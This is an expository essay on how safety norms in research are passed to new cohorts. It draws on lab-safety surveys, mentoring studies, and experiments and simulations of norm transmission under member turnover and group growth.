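# How safety norms pass between generations of technical researchers

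## What a safety norm is and how to tell whether it was passed on

Scientists and engineers sometimes discover that their own research could do serious harm, and agree on how to handle it. They may adopt a safer way of working, postpone certain experiments, or decide they should warn the public. Then they retire or change jobs, or the field grows until they are a small minority. Later researchers took no part in the agreement, so whether they follow it depends on what others teach them or they pick up for themselves.

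Four fields have gone through this over several decades. In physics, the danger was the atomic bomb, which physicists and engineers built within seven years of the discovery of nuclear fission. In recombinant DNA research, which joins genetic material from different organisms, biologists in the early 1970s feared that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus, for example, might escape and infect people. In virology, a worker can catch or release a dangerous virus, and some experiments make a virus more contagious or more deadly. In cryptography, the study of secret codes, an undetected flaw in a cipher exposes everyone who relies on it, and governments can use the field's methods for surveillance. AI research is the newer case, where the danger is that people use AI systems to cause harm or that the systems act against their operators' intentions.

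### Norms and newcomers

A norm is a shared expectation in a group about what its members should do, backed by approval or disapproval. It doesn't have to be written down. The disapproval can be as slight as a look, a correction or some gossip, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020). A newcomer has to work out what the rule is, whom it binds and what happens to people who break it. Some of this is taught explicitly, but people also tend to copy what most of the group does and what members with high standing do.

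What a group does can differ from what it approves of. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Norms in the Wild* summarises the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which people prefer to follow a norm provided they expect others to follow it and expect others to think they should. A student who joins a laboratory where everyone recommends goggles but nobody wears them has only the second expectation, and may well conclude that the recommendation doesn't apply to people who work there.

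A safety norm is a norm about preventing harm from research. It can concern how people do the work, which work they do or what they publish. Other norms can encourage researchers to accept harm. The chemist August Kekulé recalled Justus von Liebig welcoming him into his laboratory in the 1840s with the advice that anyone who wanted to become a chemist had to ruin his health. Ménard and Trant (2020) retell the story in *A review and critique of academic lab safety research* and find that the belief that injuries are part of the job is still common in the profession. Supervisors and colleagues can pass on that belief as easily as they can pass on a safety norm.

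Socialisation is the process by which newcomers learn and adopt a group's norms, good or bad. A cohort here is the group of researchers who enter a field or organisation in the same period. The word more often refers to people born in the same years, but the encyclopedia article *Cohort Change* also applies it to a new intake of graduate students or employees. Turnover is the replacement of departing members by new ones. Ryder (1985), in *The Cohort as a Concept in the Study of Social Change*, called this process in whole societies "demographic metabolism" and saw new cohorts as both a possible threat to stability and an opportunity for change. Turnover can remove people who remember an accident as well as people who think accidents are part of the job. *Safer Science*, in the trade magazine Lab Manager, gives the high turnover in university laboratories, where inexperienced researchers keep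 arriving, as one reason a strong safety culture is hard to maintain there.

Safety culture means the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organisation treats risk when nobody is enforcing a rule. A group of experts advising the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term in 1986, in its report on the Chernobyl accident. In *Safety Culture* (IAEA, 1991), the group defined it as the characteristics and attitudes which ensure that safety issues get the attention they warrant, as an overriding priority, and added that good procedures fall short if staff carry them out mechanically. Safety culture is therefore wider than any single norm, and staff who have it should also do tolerably well with hazards that have no procedure yet.

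### Three kinds of safety norm

A working-practice norm is about how to carry out hazardous work. One example is the norm against mouth-pipetting, which means measuring out liquids by sucking them up a glass tube. Laboratory workers used to do this, and sometimes swallowed the liquid. The norm against it has spread widely, though not everywhere. Ménard and Trant list mouth-pipetting among obsolete techniques, and *A Cross-Sectional Survey to Assess Biorisk Management System* reports that about 93% of the laboratories it covered in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, Pakistan, restricted it.

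A restraint norm is about which work to postpone, refuse or keep unpublished. In 1974 a group of molecular biologists asked colleagues around the world to hold off on certain gene-splicing experiments until someone had assessed the risks. A biologist who shelved a planned experiment in response was following a restraint norm.

A public-duty norm is the expectation that researchers speak and act on how their field's results are used. A physicist who spends evenings explaining to voters what a nuclear weapon does to a city is following this norm.

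A field can pass on one of these norms and lose another, because following them requires different things. Careful handling protects the person doing it, and colleagues at the next bench can see it. Restraint means giving up a result that a rival may then publish. Public duty takes time away from research and mostly benefits people outside the field, who have no say in promotions. A virologist can be scrupulous about gloves and air filters and still see no reason to hesitate over the experiment itself. A general finding that "scientists take safety seriously" is therefore nearly useless unless we know which kind of norm the respondents had in mind. In laboratory surveys, it is nearly always working practice.

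### The channels

A channel is a means by which a norm reaches newcomers. Six recur in the history of these fields.

Supervisors pass on norms most directly. Guston (1993), in *Mentorship and the Research Training Experience*, defines a mentor as the person directly responsible for a trainee's professional development, which covers both technique and unspoken standards, such as which data to use and who counts as an author. Guston calls mentoring "a replicative phenomenon", since trainees may later treat their own trainees as their mentors treated them. Norms and bad habits can therefore outlast the people who first held them. In large groups, the head may rarely be at the bench, and a postdoctoral researcher on a short contract often does the teaching instead.

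Courses can reach a whole cohort, including students whose supervisors never raise the subject. Funders can make these courses compulsory. The US National Institutes of Health has required training in responsible research conduct since 1989 and the National Science Foundation since 2009, according to the National Academies' *Fostering Integrity in Research* (2017).

Written rules outlast their authors, but somebody has to check that people follow them and be able to penalize those who don't. Huising and Silbey's *Constructing Consequences for Noncompliance* describes one university's attempt to build such a system for laboratory hazards, even though professors were used to ignoring the rules.

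An institution's local committees examine proposed work, often before it starts. For example, review boards examine research on human subjects, and biosafety committees examine work with engineered organisms. A researcher who has to fill in the committee's form encounters the norm even if no one has taught it to them.

Professional bodies set expectations across a discipline through codes, journals and honours. Since 2017, the American Chemical Society has told authors to include hazard warnings in experimental papers "as appropriate". Ménard and Trant point out that this phrase leaves the decision to authors and reviewers.

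Researchers join or support campaigning organisations to argue a case in public. The Federation of American Scientists, which veterans of the atomic bomb project founded in 1945, is an early example. Such organisations can keep a public-duty norm going for decades, though mainly among people who choose to join.

Several channels can fail at once. In December 2008 Sheharbano Sangji, a 23-year-old research assistant at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), was transferring a chemical that ignites in air. It spilled and set fire to her clothes. She was not wearing a lab coat, and she died of her burns the following month. Her supervisor said he had not trained her to handle such chemicals. A postdoctoral researcher thought he might have given her some general guidance, but he did not follow the manufacturer's safety instructions himself and did not believe he had ever read them.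 *Rank Has Its Privileges* (Basbug, Cavicchi and Silbey, 2022) recounts that university inspectors had noticed missing lab coats two months before the accident and told the supervisor, but never followed up. Safety staff at UCLA said they had no power to impose sanctions. In 2015 the American Association for the Advancement of Science dropped the supervisor's nomination for a fellowship, an honour that members receive from their peers, after Sangji's family wrote to object, so in this case the disapproval that is supposed to back a norm came from outside the profession.

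### Three tests of transmission

To say that a norm "was passed on" can mean at least three things, which run from weak to strong:

1. Newcomers know the norm. They can state it, and perhaps say that they agree with it.
2. Newcomers follow it in ordinary work, when following it is easy or merely dull.
3. Newcomers follow it when it costs them something, such as a deadline, a publication, a grant or a job.

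Exams and questionnaires can show what people know, but to find out whether they ordinarily comply, someone has to watch them work or check records they did not write themselves. Basbug and colleagues examined a large university's safety inspection records and found a group of well-funded, high-status, tenured researchers whose violations persisted after inspectors had reported them. If newcomers copy people of high standing, these researchers' habits are among those the next cohort is most likely to pick up.

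Compliance that requires sacrifice is the hardest to observe, because safety and self-interest must have conflicted and somebody must have recorded what happened. The IAEA's experts suggested asking, among other things, whether staff stick to procedures when quicker methods are available, and how managers talk about delays in restarting a reactor for safety reasons. Sticking to procedures takes a few extra minutes, but in the history of the four fields, complying with a safety norm sometimes meant losing a career. This test matters most because a norm that people drop as soon as it requires sacrifice gives little protection against the accidents and misuses that haste and competition cause.

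The disappearance of mouth-pipetting is weak evidence of what laboratory workers would give up for safety, because the substitute is cheap and convenient. People may also comply because they fear an inspector, in which case compliance should fade when the inspections do. And people can follow a procedure without knowing what it is for, so they pass the test of ordinary work but don't know how to adapt the procedure when the technique changes.

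When researchers follow a norm of restraint, they leave an experiment undone or a paper unpublished, and from outside this looks the same as a lack of interest. Violations are much easier to find, so the historical record probably undercounts the times researchers held back.

### Why surveys mostly reach only knowledge

Most of the systematic evidence comes from questionnaires, which record what people know, approve of or are willing to report. In 2012 the journal *Nature*, UCLA and the software firm BioRAFT surveyed about 2,400 scientists. Lab Manager's *Lab Safety Practices Fall Short of Perceived Safety* reported that 91% said they understood the minimum training requirements for their work, while 54% said they did not wear a lab coat at all times. The lab coat figure casts doubt on the successful transmission that the training figure seems to show. The true share who don't always wear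 a coat may well be higher, since respondents had to admit to it.

Respondents often describe themselves as they would like to appear. In *Knowledge and self-reported practice of laboratory biosafety among medical laboratory professionals*, a survey of hospital staff in Mogadishu, 96% reported following standard operating procedures, but only 54% knew the colour code for infectious waste. It is hard to see how both figures could describe daily practice, assuming the procedures cover waste. The answers also depend on whom one asks. In the 2012 survey, according to Scientific American's *Safety Survey Reveals Lab Risks*, about 40% of junior scientists said that people worked alone in their laboratory every day, against 26% of senior ones. The juniors spend longer at the bench and are probably nearer the truth. (The organisers did not draw a random sample, so none of these percentages stands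 for scientists in general.)

Ménard and Trant found no research on whether people with better safety attitudes behave more safely, and no study of how laboratory heads train their staff or were themselves trained. Similarly, the National Academies report that most assessments of ethics courses measured knowledge or decision-making on set cases, and only a few tried to measure behaviour. A survey can ask people whether they would follow a norm under pressure, but their answers are a poor guide to what they then do.

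### Research integrity as a stand-in

Because safety data are this thin, evidence on research integrity (honesty in doing and reporting research) often has to stand in for them. Social scientists have surveyed integrity far more often, partly because the big American funders' course requirements gave them something to evaluate. The results resemble those on safety. *Normative dissonance in science*, a survey of 3,247 early- and mid-career US scientists, found that most subscribed to the ideals of good conduct, yet on average they saw other scientists' behaviour as breaking those ideals more than keeping them. Vanity may explain some of that gap, since a Swedish study described in Lab Manager's *Researchers Overestimate Their Own Honesty* found that researchers tend to believe the best about themselves and their own field.

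This substitution carries risks. Hardly any scientist defends making up data, but many will argue in good faith that a dangerous experiment should go ahead, so a newcomer who ignores a restraint norm may have learned it and rejected it. A field also has its own reason to police invented results, because they mislead colleagues, while an escaped virus or a misused discovery mostly hurts outsiders. For both reasons, integrity surveys probably make the transmission of restraint and public-duty norms look better than it is. They could make the transmission of working-practice norms look worse than it is, because careless workers tend to injure themselves first.

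Comparisons between channels should carry over from honesty to safety better than percentages do. If supervisors shape honesty more than courses do, they plausibly shape safety more too. But nearly all supervisors at least say they value honesty, while they disagree about restraint. A supervisor who thinks a danger is exaggerated will pass that opinion on too, perhaps just as effectively.

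## What experiments and models show about norms under turnover and growth

Nobody can rerun a profession's history with slower hiring or better teaching, but since the 1950s psychologists, sociologists and economists have imitated the process on a small scale. In their experiments, a group works on a task while the experimenter replaces its members or adds new ones. The participants are mostly students, and the norms concern guesses, anagrams and small sums of money, but the experimenter can observe behavior directly and control what each newcomer can learn from existing members.

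### Replacing members one at a time

The psychologists Jacobs and Campbell published the best-known experiment of this kind in 1961. They used an illusion in which a stationary point of light in a completely dark room seems to drift by a few centimetres. People who estimate the drift aloud tend to follow the estimates they have just heard. Jacobs and Campbell filled their first groups mainly with confederates, who secretly worked for them and announced absurdly large distances, and the genuine participants gave inflated estimates too. The experimenters then replaced the confederates with ordinary participants, a few at a time, and later replaced those participants with new ones.

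*The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution* (Mesoudi and Whiten, 2008) reports that the exaggeration remained detectable for about four or five generations after the last confederate left, counting each replacement as one generation. Estimates then returned to the level of groups that had never had a confederate.

The norm persisted after the people who planted it had left, which is the minimum a safety norm must do. But it weakened with each replacement, because newcomers could also see the light for themselves. Jacobs and Campbell concluded that social influence alone can't sustain an arbitrary tradition when every new member pulls it back towards what people would naturally report. Weick and Gilfillan later planted task strategies instead of a false belief. Their groups passed on an effective strategy for several generations and quickly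 dropped a more complicated alternative.

Safety norms can look as arbitrary to a newcomer as a false estimate, though they aren't. Serious accidents are rare, so a researcher who cuts a corner for five years will probably see nothing go wrong, and will have personal evidence that the older generation exaggerated. If only colleagues' expectations support a precaution, it could fade as the planted estimates did, even though it is sound. A precaution that also makes the day's work easier is much more likely to last.

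The sociologist Lynne Zucker repeated the light experiment in 1977 with instructions that stressed membership of an organisation. Mesoudi and Whiten report that newcomers then reproduced the large planted estimate significantly more faithfully, and suggest that people conform most readily inside an explicit group. Zucker's 1987 review of research on institutions points to a different explanation that would also fit. It describes institutional practices as rule-like, existing outside the people who follow them, and as part of formal structures that don't depend on who is in post. Participants may have taken the estimate as the way the job is done and stopped checking it against what they saw.

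This result is mixed for safety, because wording alone made a false estimate last longer. A real laboratory's standing can presumably do the same for the belief that injuries are part of the job.

### Teaching the newcomer

The light experiment left little room for teaching. In *Cultural evolution in laboratory microsocieties including traditions of rule giving*, Baum, Richerson and colleagues (2004) gave participants a reason to teach and recorded what they taught. They put 278 students at the University of California, Davis, into groups of four that solved anagrams for cash. Every 12 minutes the experimenter replaced the longest-serving member with someone new, so nobody from the original group was left after four replacements. Each group continued for 10 to 15 generations.

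Before each anagram, the group had to agree on a red card or a blue one. Solving a red anagram paid each member 10 cents. A blue one paid 25 cents, but the group then had to wait one, two or three minutes, depending on the session. An anagram took about a minute on average, so red paid roughly 10 cents a minute. Blue paid about 12 cents a minute with the shortest wait, 8 with the middle one and 6 with the longest. With the two longer waits, red earned more per minute even though blue paid more per anagram, and a group could learn this and pass it on.

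With the three-minute pause, all six groups strongly preferred red by the fourth generation and mostly kept to it, with two temporary shifts back to blue. With two minutes, the groups generally came to prefer red, but their choices varied more. With one minute, when blue was slightly better, they leaned towards blue without settling on it. Some anagrams took much longer than others, which nearly hid the difference in pay. Traditions were strongest where members could tell from their own earnings that following the rule paid more. This suggests that precautions against rare disasters are harder to pass on, because hardly anyone sees their benefits in an ordinary year.

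The groups began instructing newcomers almost immediately, and later generations continued at a steady rate. Baum and colleagues sorted the instructions into three types. Accurate statements, such as an explanation of what a blue card paid and what followed it, were about eight times as common as false ones, which the researchers called myths. Myths were about eight times as common as orders given without explanation, such as "Just choose red".

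The myths usually pushed newcomers towards what the group already did. For instance, members told newcomers that the pauses lasted five minutes. Myths made up about 10% of the instructions in the sessions with two- and three-minute pauses, compared with 4% in those with one-minute pauses, so they were more common in groups with stronger traditions. The researchers guess that members exaggerated to get newcomers to comply faster, but they didn't record whether any newcomers resisted. Ignorance probably contributed too, since few participants timed the pauses even though at least half wore watches.

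Exaggeration may work well enough over 12 minutes, but it looks riskier over a career, because a young researcher who learns that one warning was inflated has some reason to doubt the others. In 13 of the 72 generations with the longest pause, the groups used a more honest method. They chose blue once at the start so that the newcomer could experience the pause, but laboratories can't demonstrate most of their hazards with so little harm.

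Single individuals had a large influence. Usually one person worked out how long the pause was and what the group lost by it, and started the tradition of accurate instruction. Talkative members set a habit of conversation that continued after they left. In two pilot sessions with a two-minute pause, nobody worked it out, and the groups settled rigidly on blue. When the experimenter eventually made them choose red a few times, they mostly failed to notice that no pause followed, and went straight back to blue. A group can therefore pass on a bad norm quite reliably when its members have stopped looking at the alternatives.

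The groups had a selfish reason to teach, because one confused newcomer could hold up everybody's pay. Baum and colleagues designed the consensus rule to encourage teaching, and they expect senior members would teach less if each person chose and solved anagrams alone. Research groups also differ in how much their members depend on a newcomer's competence. Colleagues who share a containment room need the newcomer to get the procedure right immediately, while a supervisor whose student works on a separate project can put off the conversation about hazards for months without being personally affected.

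Mesoudi and Whiten describe an experiment by the economists Schotter and Sopher, in which two players earned money only if they picked the same one of two options, and each player earned more from a different option. Successive pairs received either a record of what all earlier pairs had chosen and earned, or advice from the previous pair with reasons. Pairs given advice kept to one convention for long stretches, with brief periods of change, while pairs given only the record kept fluctuating. This suggests that a file of past incidents may help newcomers less than someone telling them what to do and why.

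Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had people pass a story along a chain, each recalling it for the next person. Mesoudi and Whiten report that the stories shrank to their gist and shifted towards what the tellers already believed, and later studies largely confirmed this. A safety rule passed on only by word of mouth would probably keep its instruction but lose the conditions under which it applies.

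Mesoudi and Whiten point out that several of these studies, including the anagram experiment, did not give a single person working alone as much time as a whole chain of newcomers had. Some of the improvement over the generations might therefore have come from practice rather than from anything passed on. This casts more doubt on the claim that traditions get better with time than on the claim that newcomers learn them, since the researchers watched the teaching happen.

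### Growth when the least careful person decides the outcome

In the anagram groups, three experienced people received each newcomer. A field that is growing quickly can't offer that. Economists have studied growth with the minimum-effort game, in which each player chooses an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others, and everyone's pay depends on the lowest effort anyone chose. Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, used these payoffs, in cents per round:

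| Lowest effort in group | Own effort: 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | | | | | | | 90 |
| 6 | | | | | | 80 | 70 |
| 5 | | | | | 70 | 60 | 50 |
| 4 | | | | 60 | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| 3 | | | 50 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| 2 | | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| 1 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 | −10 | −20 | −30 |

Each payoff in the table, in cents, is 20 + 20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 10 × (own effort). If everyone chooses 7, everyone earns 90 cents, and anyone who lowered their effort would earn less. If everyone chooses 1, the group is stuck at 30 cents each, because anyone who raised their effort alone would also earn less. Any effort level that all members share is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no member can gain by changing only their own effort.

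Biological containment has a similar structure. If one person in twelve props open the door, protection is roughly the same as if all twelve did, and the eleven careful people get no benefit from the inconvenience they accepted.

The game gets harder as the group grows because it becomes less likely that all the others will choose 7. Choosing 7 instead of 6 gains 10 cents if they all do and loses 10 cents if any of them doesn't, so it pays only if the chance that they all choose 7 is above one half. With one partner, that partner has to be more than 50% likely to choose 7, while with eleven others deciding independently, each has to be about 94% likely to. People can therefore be fairly optimistic about every one of their colleagues and still have good reason not to choose 7.

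Earlier experiments collected by Weber support this. By the fifth round, 86% of pairs had settled on 7, compared with 18% of groups of three and none of the groups of six. In all 14 groups with eight or more members, at least one person was choosing 1.

Weber wanted to know whether a large group could succeed if it started small. In all five control sessions, 12 students played together from the beginning, and the lowest effort fell to 1. In the growth sessions, two students first played alone for several rounds and nearly always reached 7. The others then joined, almost always one at a time, on a schedule that everyone knew in advance. In nine of these sessions, the newcomers had seen the lowest effort in every earlier round, and everyone knew that they had. In three, the newcomers waited in another room and joined without knowing those results.

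Of the nine groups whose newcomers knew the history, five held a minimum of 3 or more for at least two rounds after reaching 12 members, and three of those five held the maximum of 7. No group of that size had managed this before. Three others had fallen to 1 by the time they reached 12 members, and the last reached 12 with a minimum of 4 but soon dropped. All three groups whose newcomers didn't know the history collapsed, falling below 7 by the time they had four members and to 1 by the time they had eight.

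In each of the three sessions, at least six of the ten newcomers chose less than 7 on their first turn, so one bad recruit doesn't explain the collapses. In Weber's model of the game, an uninformed newcomer also makes everyone less certain, including the incumbents, who know that the newcomer is guessing and have to guess in turn. An induction course therefore also helps the people who never attend it, because they can keep up their own standards with more confidence if they know that new colleagues have heard what the standards are.

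The experiment had few groups, and when Weber counts each as a single observation, the advantage of the groups with history over both the control groups and the groups without history is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The complete failure of the control groups is much better established, since earlier experiments found the same thing. Slow, informed growth made success possible here, but the odds were rather worse than even if success means more than a token level of effort.

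Some groups learned to expect effort to fall when they grew. In one session the lowest effort fell by 1 when the group grew, members came to expect this, and several began lowering their own effort in advance. In a related experiment that Weber describes, a group developed the convention that the lowest effort fell whenever someone joined and rose by 1 in each round without an arrival, and all 12 members followed it precisely. A widely shared belief that growth ruins standards could therefore help to ruin them, even though nobody wants that.

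That related experiment also had participants act as managers who controlled how fast their groups grew. All four grew their groups too quickly at first, and effort dropped. Two started again with small groups, grew them more slowly and reached 12 members with a minimum effort of 6 or 7. Real organisations can rarely dismiss almost everyone and start over, and Weber offers no remedy for a group that is already large and careless.

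### Growth when everyone is tempted to cheat

In the minimum-effort game, a player who trusts the others has no reason to cheat, which makes norms easier to sustain. Many working-practice norms, such as keeping a shared room clean, fit this model, but restraint norms fit it badly. A biologist who expects every rival to postpone an experiment may be more tempted to run it, because the first publication is still available.

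In *Growing Groups, Cooperation, and the Rate of Entry*, Ranehill, Schneider and Weber (2014) added growth to a game in which a player always earns more by keeping money than by contributing it. In each round, every player received 20 units and decided how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by a factor that rose with group size, from about 1.3 for two people to 2 for six, and divided it equally among the members. In a group of six, a player therefore got back only a third of each unit they contributed. But if everyone contributed everything, each member of a group of six earned 40 units, compared with about 26 in a pair. If nobody contributed, each player earned 20.

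The experiment used 252 students in Zurich, in sets of six, and lasted about two hours. After one round together, the two highest contributors in each set formed a pair and the other four formed a separate group. Over the next ten rounds, the pairs contributed an average of 15.9 units and the groups of four 5.4. The experimenters then announced that people would move from the uncooperative group into the cooperative one. In 14 sets, all four moved at once. In another 14, one person moved every second round. In the last 14, the members of the cooperative group voted each round on how many to admit.

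Once all six people were together, the groups that had grown slowly contributed 9.7 units on average over six rounds, compared with 5.7 for those that had grown quickly. The difference narrowly misses statistical significance at the 5% level when each set counts as one observation, but regressions that control for earlier differences support it more strongly. The newcomers changed most, giving 8.9 units after slow growth and 4.8 after fast growth. The original pairs earned more than before when growth was slow and slightly less when it was fast.

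However, the slowly grown groups didn't preserve the old norm. They contributed well below what the pairs had, and their contributions fell to 6.7 units over the last ten rounds, compared with 3.4 in the quickly grown groups. Some of that late decline is typical of games with a known end. Still, slow growth seems to have delayed the norm's decline more than it prevented it. This is a weaker result than Weber's best groups achieved, and probably a better guide to restraint.

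Much of the harm to cooperation came before any newcomer arrived. In the three rounds between the announcement and the first move, pairs that expected four people at once contributed 10.0 units, while pairs that expected one at a time contributed 15.5. The pairs expecting one at a time had already been slightly more generous, but after adjusting for this, Ranehill and colleagues still estimated the effect at about 4 units out of 20. So a drop in standards after a hiring wave doesn't prove that the newcomers caused it. Existing staff may have stopped making an effort because they expected the newcomers not to make one.

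The groups that voted grew cautiously. They admitted slightly more than one person on average over the first two rounds of voting and then slowed down, ending at an average size of 4.3. The most common final size was three, and only three of the 14 groups reached six. Groups of three kept their contributions high, at 15.4 units, whereas those that grew to six averaged 2.8. Size doesn't explain all of that gap, because the groups that grew to six had been less cooperative to start with. By stopping early, the voting groups gave up the larger multiplier and earned about as little as the groups that grew all at once.

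Newcomers opposed further entry most strongly. Original members voted to admit someone 41% of the time, while people who had just been admitted did so 16% of the time. The difference remained after Ranehill and colleagues controlled for how much each person had contributed in the opening round.

They also tested their reasoning with a simulation, using preferences and beliefs that other researchers had measured in 140 people. Slow growth produced higher contributions in 579 of 1,000 runs and lower ones in 355. The advantage was more consistent when the simulated players relied heavily on their beliefs about others and revised those beliefs slowly. Slow growth thus helps on average, by changing what members expect of one another, but it will often fail to help in a particular case.

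Ranehill and colleagues warn that fast growth can still be the better choice when newcomers have much to gain. The experiment was also deliberately harsh, because every newcomer was a relatively low contributor who had just come from an uncooperative group. New graduate students don't usually arrive with such a record, although researchers who move from a careless laboratory to a careful one might.

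### Simulating a whole organisation

Laboratory groups stop at about a dozen people, so researchers have used simulation to study larger ones. J. Richard Harrison and Glenn Carroll, both scholars of organisations, published a model of cultural transmission in 1991 and continued to develop it. In *Culture and Demography in Organizations* (2021 edition), they use a formal model of hiring, socialisation (members influencing one another) and employee turnover to simulate what happens to an organisation's culture.

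The model's main variable is each member's enculturation, meaning how far that person has taken on the organisation's culture. *The dynamics of cultural influence networks* (Carroll and Harrison, 2002) sets out the updating rule for a version in which every member influences every other member to some degree. Over time, a member's enculturation shifts in response to the influence of all the others, and the weight of each tie between two people shifts according to how culturally similar they are.

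If similar people come to influence each other more, as the second half of that rule assumes, then socialisation depends on who else has just arrived. A lone recruit among forty veterans has no similar peers and gradually absorbs the veterans' views. Forty recruits who arrive together resemble each other more than they resemble the veterans, so their influence on one another can grow while the veterans' influence on them weakens. The cohort can then settle on its own norms even if every veteran is as willing to teach as before.

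Harrison and Carroll found that entry, exit and growth play a central part in shaping an organisation's culture, and that modelling them leads to conclusions one wouldn't reach by studying socialisation alone. For example, turnover can strengthen a culture without anyone learning anything, if the people who fit in worst leave first. Turnover would instead weaken a safety norm if the people who resign are those most troubled by its neglect. One can therefore learn little from the number of departures without knowing who left and why.

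The results of these simulations depend on assumptions about how strongly people influence one another, which is hard to measure in a real firm. In *Shape up or ship out*, Kitts and Trowbridge (2007) re-examined a formal model of this kind to test how robust earlier published conclusions were and under what conditions they held. Such simulations are best taken as demonstrations of what could happen. They also give readers a reason to ask about hiring and departures whenever someone explains a change in culture by training alone.

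### How many people are new

If an organisation grows and loses people at steady rates, simple arithmetic gives the share of its staff who are newcomers, without any assumptions about influence. The following calculation illustrates this with invented rates.

Let g be the yearly growth rate of the headcount and q the yearly rate at which people leave, both constant and continuous. To grow at rate g while losing people at rate q, the organisation has to hire at rate g + q. Now consider the people it hired s years ago. There were fewer of them than this year's recruits, by a factor of e^(−gs), because the organisation was smaller then. Of those, only a fraction e^(−qs) are still there. Multiplying the two and adding up over all hiring dates in the last T years gives the share of staff with a tenure under T years:

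share = 1 − e^(−(g+q)T)

A headcount that doubles every year corresponds to g = 0.69. The table sets that case beside a slower-growing organisation and a stable one.

| | Tenure under 1 year | Tenure under 2 years | Median tenure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles yearly (g = 0.69), q = 0.2 | 59% | 83% | 9 months |
| Grows 30% a year (g = 0.26), q = 0.1 | 30% | 51% | 1.9 years |
| No growth (g = 0), q = 0.1 | 10% | 18% | 6.9 years |

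Suppose people need two years in an organisation before they can teach its norms. The stable organisation then has between four and five such people for every newcomer, while the one that doubles yearly has about one for every five newcomers. The anagram groups passed on their traditions with three experienced members to each newcomer, so they resemble the stable organisation and provide very little evidence about the fast-growing one.

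Growth and departures enter the formula only as a sum, so an organisation that grows 10% a year and loses nobody has the same mix of tenures as one that stays the same size and loses 10% of its staff a year. The two aren't equivalent for the survival of norms, because the growing organisation keeps everyone who remembers the original accident or agreement, though they become harder to find, while the other loses about half of them in seven years.

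The formula overstates the share of newcomers for a given overall rate of departure if recent recruits leave sooner than long-serving staff, as they often do. It also counts a person with twenty years in the field as new when they change employers, which is right for norms specific to one laboratory or company. For the norms of a whole field, g and q should describe entry into the field and departure from it, not moves between employers.

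### From student games to professions

Unlike most surveys, the experiments record behaviour, but they provide little evidence about whether people keep a norm when it requires a serious sacrifice. A student who contributes to a common pot gives up real money, but only about as much as a snack costs, and nobody's career depends on it. Norms would probably break down faster under strong temptation than they do in these games.

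Other differences point the opposite way. A member of an anagram group belonged to it for 48 minutes at most. Researchers spend years in training, form friendships, depend on their seniors for references and often come to see the field as part of who they are, all of which should make its norms stick better. They also choose their field, and employers choose among them. A profession can thus keep a norm partly by admitting people who already hold it, whereas most of these experimenters simply took whoever came next. (Ranehill and colleagues did select people, but to make cooperation harder.)

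Most of the channels through which professions pass on norms were also missing. Nobody in these games could consult a rule book, face an inspector or lose a grant. In the replacement experiments, people who left the room never came back, while retired scientists write memoirs, sit on committees and found organisations. The fading estimates of how far a light moved show that colleagues' example may not be enough by itself to preserve a norm. Because of these differences, they don't show that a profession's norm would fade in a similar number of generations.

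The largest difference between the growth games and research may be that the players agreed about the stakes. Weber's students all had the same payoff table, whereas researchers who disagree about holding back an experiment often disagree about what the payoffs are.

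## Supervisors, courses and codes of conduct: what surveys and experiments find

Most working researchers, unlike the players in these games, have a supervisor, and many have taken a course in good conduct and joined a professional body with a code. Social scientists have asked thousands of researchers what their supervisors and courses taught them, and one team has tested a code in an experiment. Most of the evidence again concerns honesty and relies on self-reports.

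### Supervisors

In 2002 Melissa Anderson of the University of Minnesota and several colleagues sent questionnaires to 7,760 scientists supported by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. They received 3,247 replies, with adjusted response rates of 43% among early-career scientists and 52% among mid-career ones. *Normative dissonance in science* draws on the same survey. The questionnaire covered eight categories of problematic behaviour, including the handling of data, the use of funds and cutting corners. In *What do mentoring and training in the responsible conduct of research*, Anderson and colleagues (2007) tested whether scientists who had received particular kinds of mentoring or training were more or less likely to admit to each category of behaviour, allowing for gender, field and type of degree.

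| | Went with less admitted misbehaviour | Went with more |
|---|---|---|
| Early-career | Mentoring on ethics, on research and on personal matters | Mentoring on finances and on professional survival; training in research ethics (data category only) |
| Mid-career | Mentoring on ethics (policy category only); training both in separate courses and within other teaching (policy, funds and cutting corners) | Nothing reported |

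Mentoring on survival means advice on how to compete and get ahead. A supervisor who gives a lot of it may be teaching students that results matter more than how they get them. But students in cut-throat laboratories probably need more of this advice and are also under more pressure to cheat, so the advice itself may do no harm. LabOnline's *Lecturing on ethics leads to misconduct* (2007) reports that Anderson found more misbehaviour where scientists felt they were competing and less where they cooperated, which fits either explanation. Five kinds of mentoring and eight kinds of behaviour also make 40 possible associations for each group, and about two would pass the usual 5% test of significance by chance even if mentoring had no effect.

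A much larger Dutch survey tested two of these kinds of mentoring again. Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues (2022), in *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors*, analysed 6,813 replies from academics in all disciplines. Respondents rated how often they had engaged in eleven questionable research practices in the past three years, such as playing down a study's flaws, on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The average score was 0.02 lower for each standard deviation increase in responsible mentoring and 0.04 higher for each standard deviation increase in survival mentoring. These effects are in the same direction as Anderson's but tiny. Pressure to publish was associated with a score 0.10 higher, and personal belief in the norms of science with a score 0.12 lower.

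The survey asked about outright fabrication and falsification using a method that adds an element of chance to each answer, so that a "yes" doesn't expose the person who gives it. Neither kind of mentoring made a detectable difference to these answers. People who thought a journal's reviewers would probably notice questionable practices admitted to less.

It would be a mistake to conclude from this that supervisors hardly matter.

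The Dutch analysis compared people who believed equally strongly in scientific norms. If good supervisors influence students mainly by persuading them of those norms, the analysis counts most of that influence as an effect of the norms and underestimates the effect of mentoring. Of the associate and full professors surveyed, 17% admitted that they often supervised junior colleagues insufficiently.

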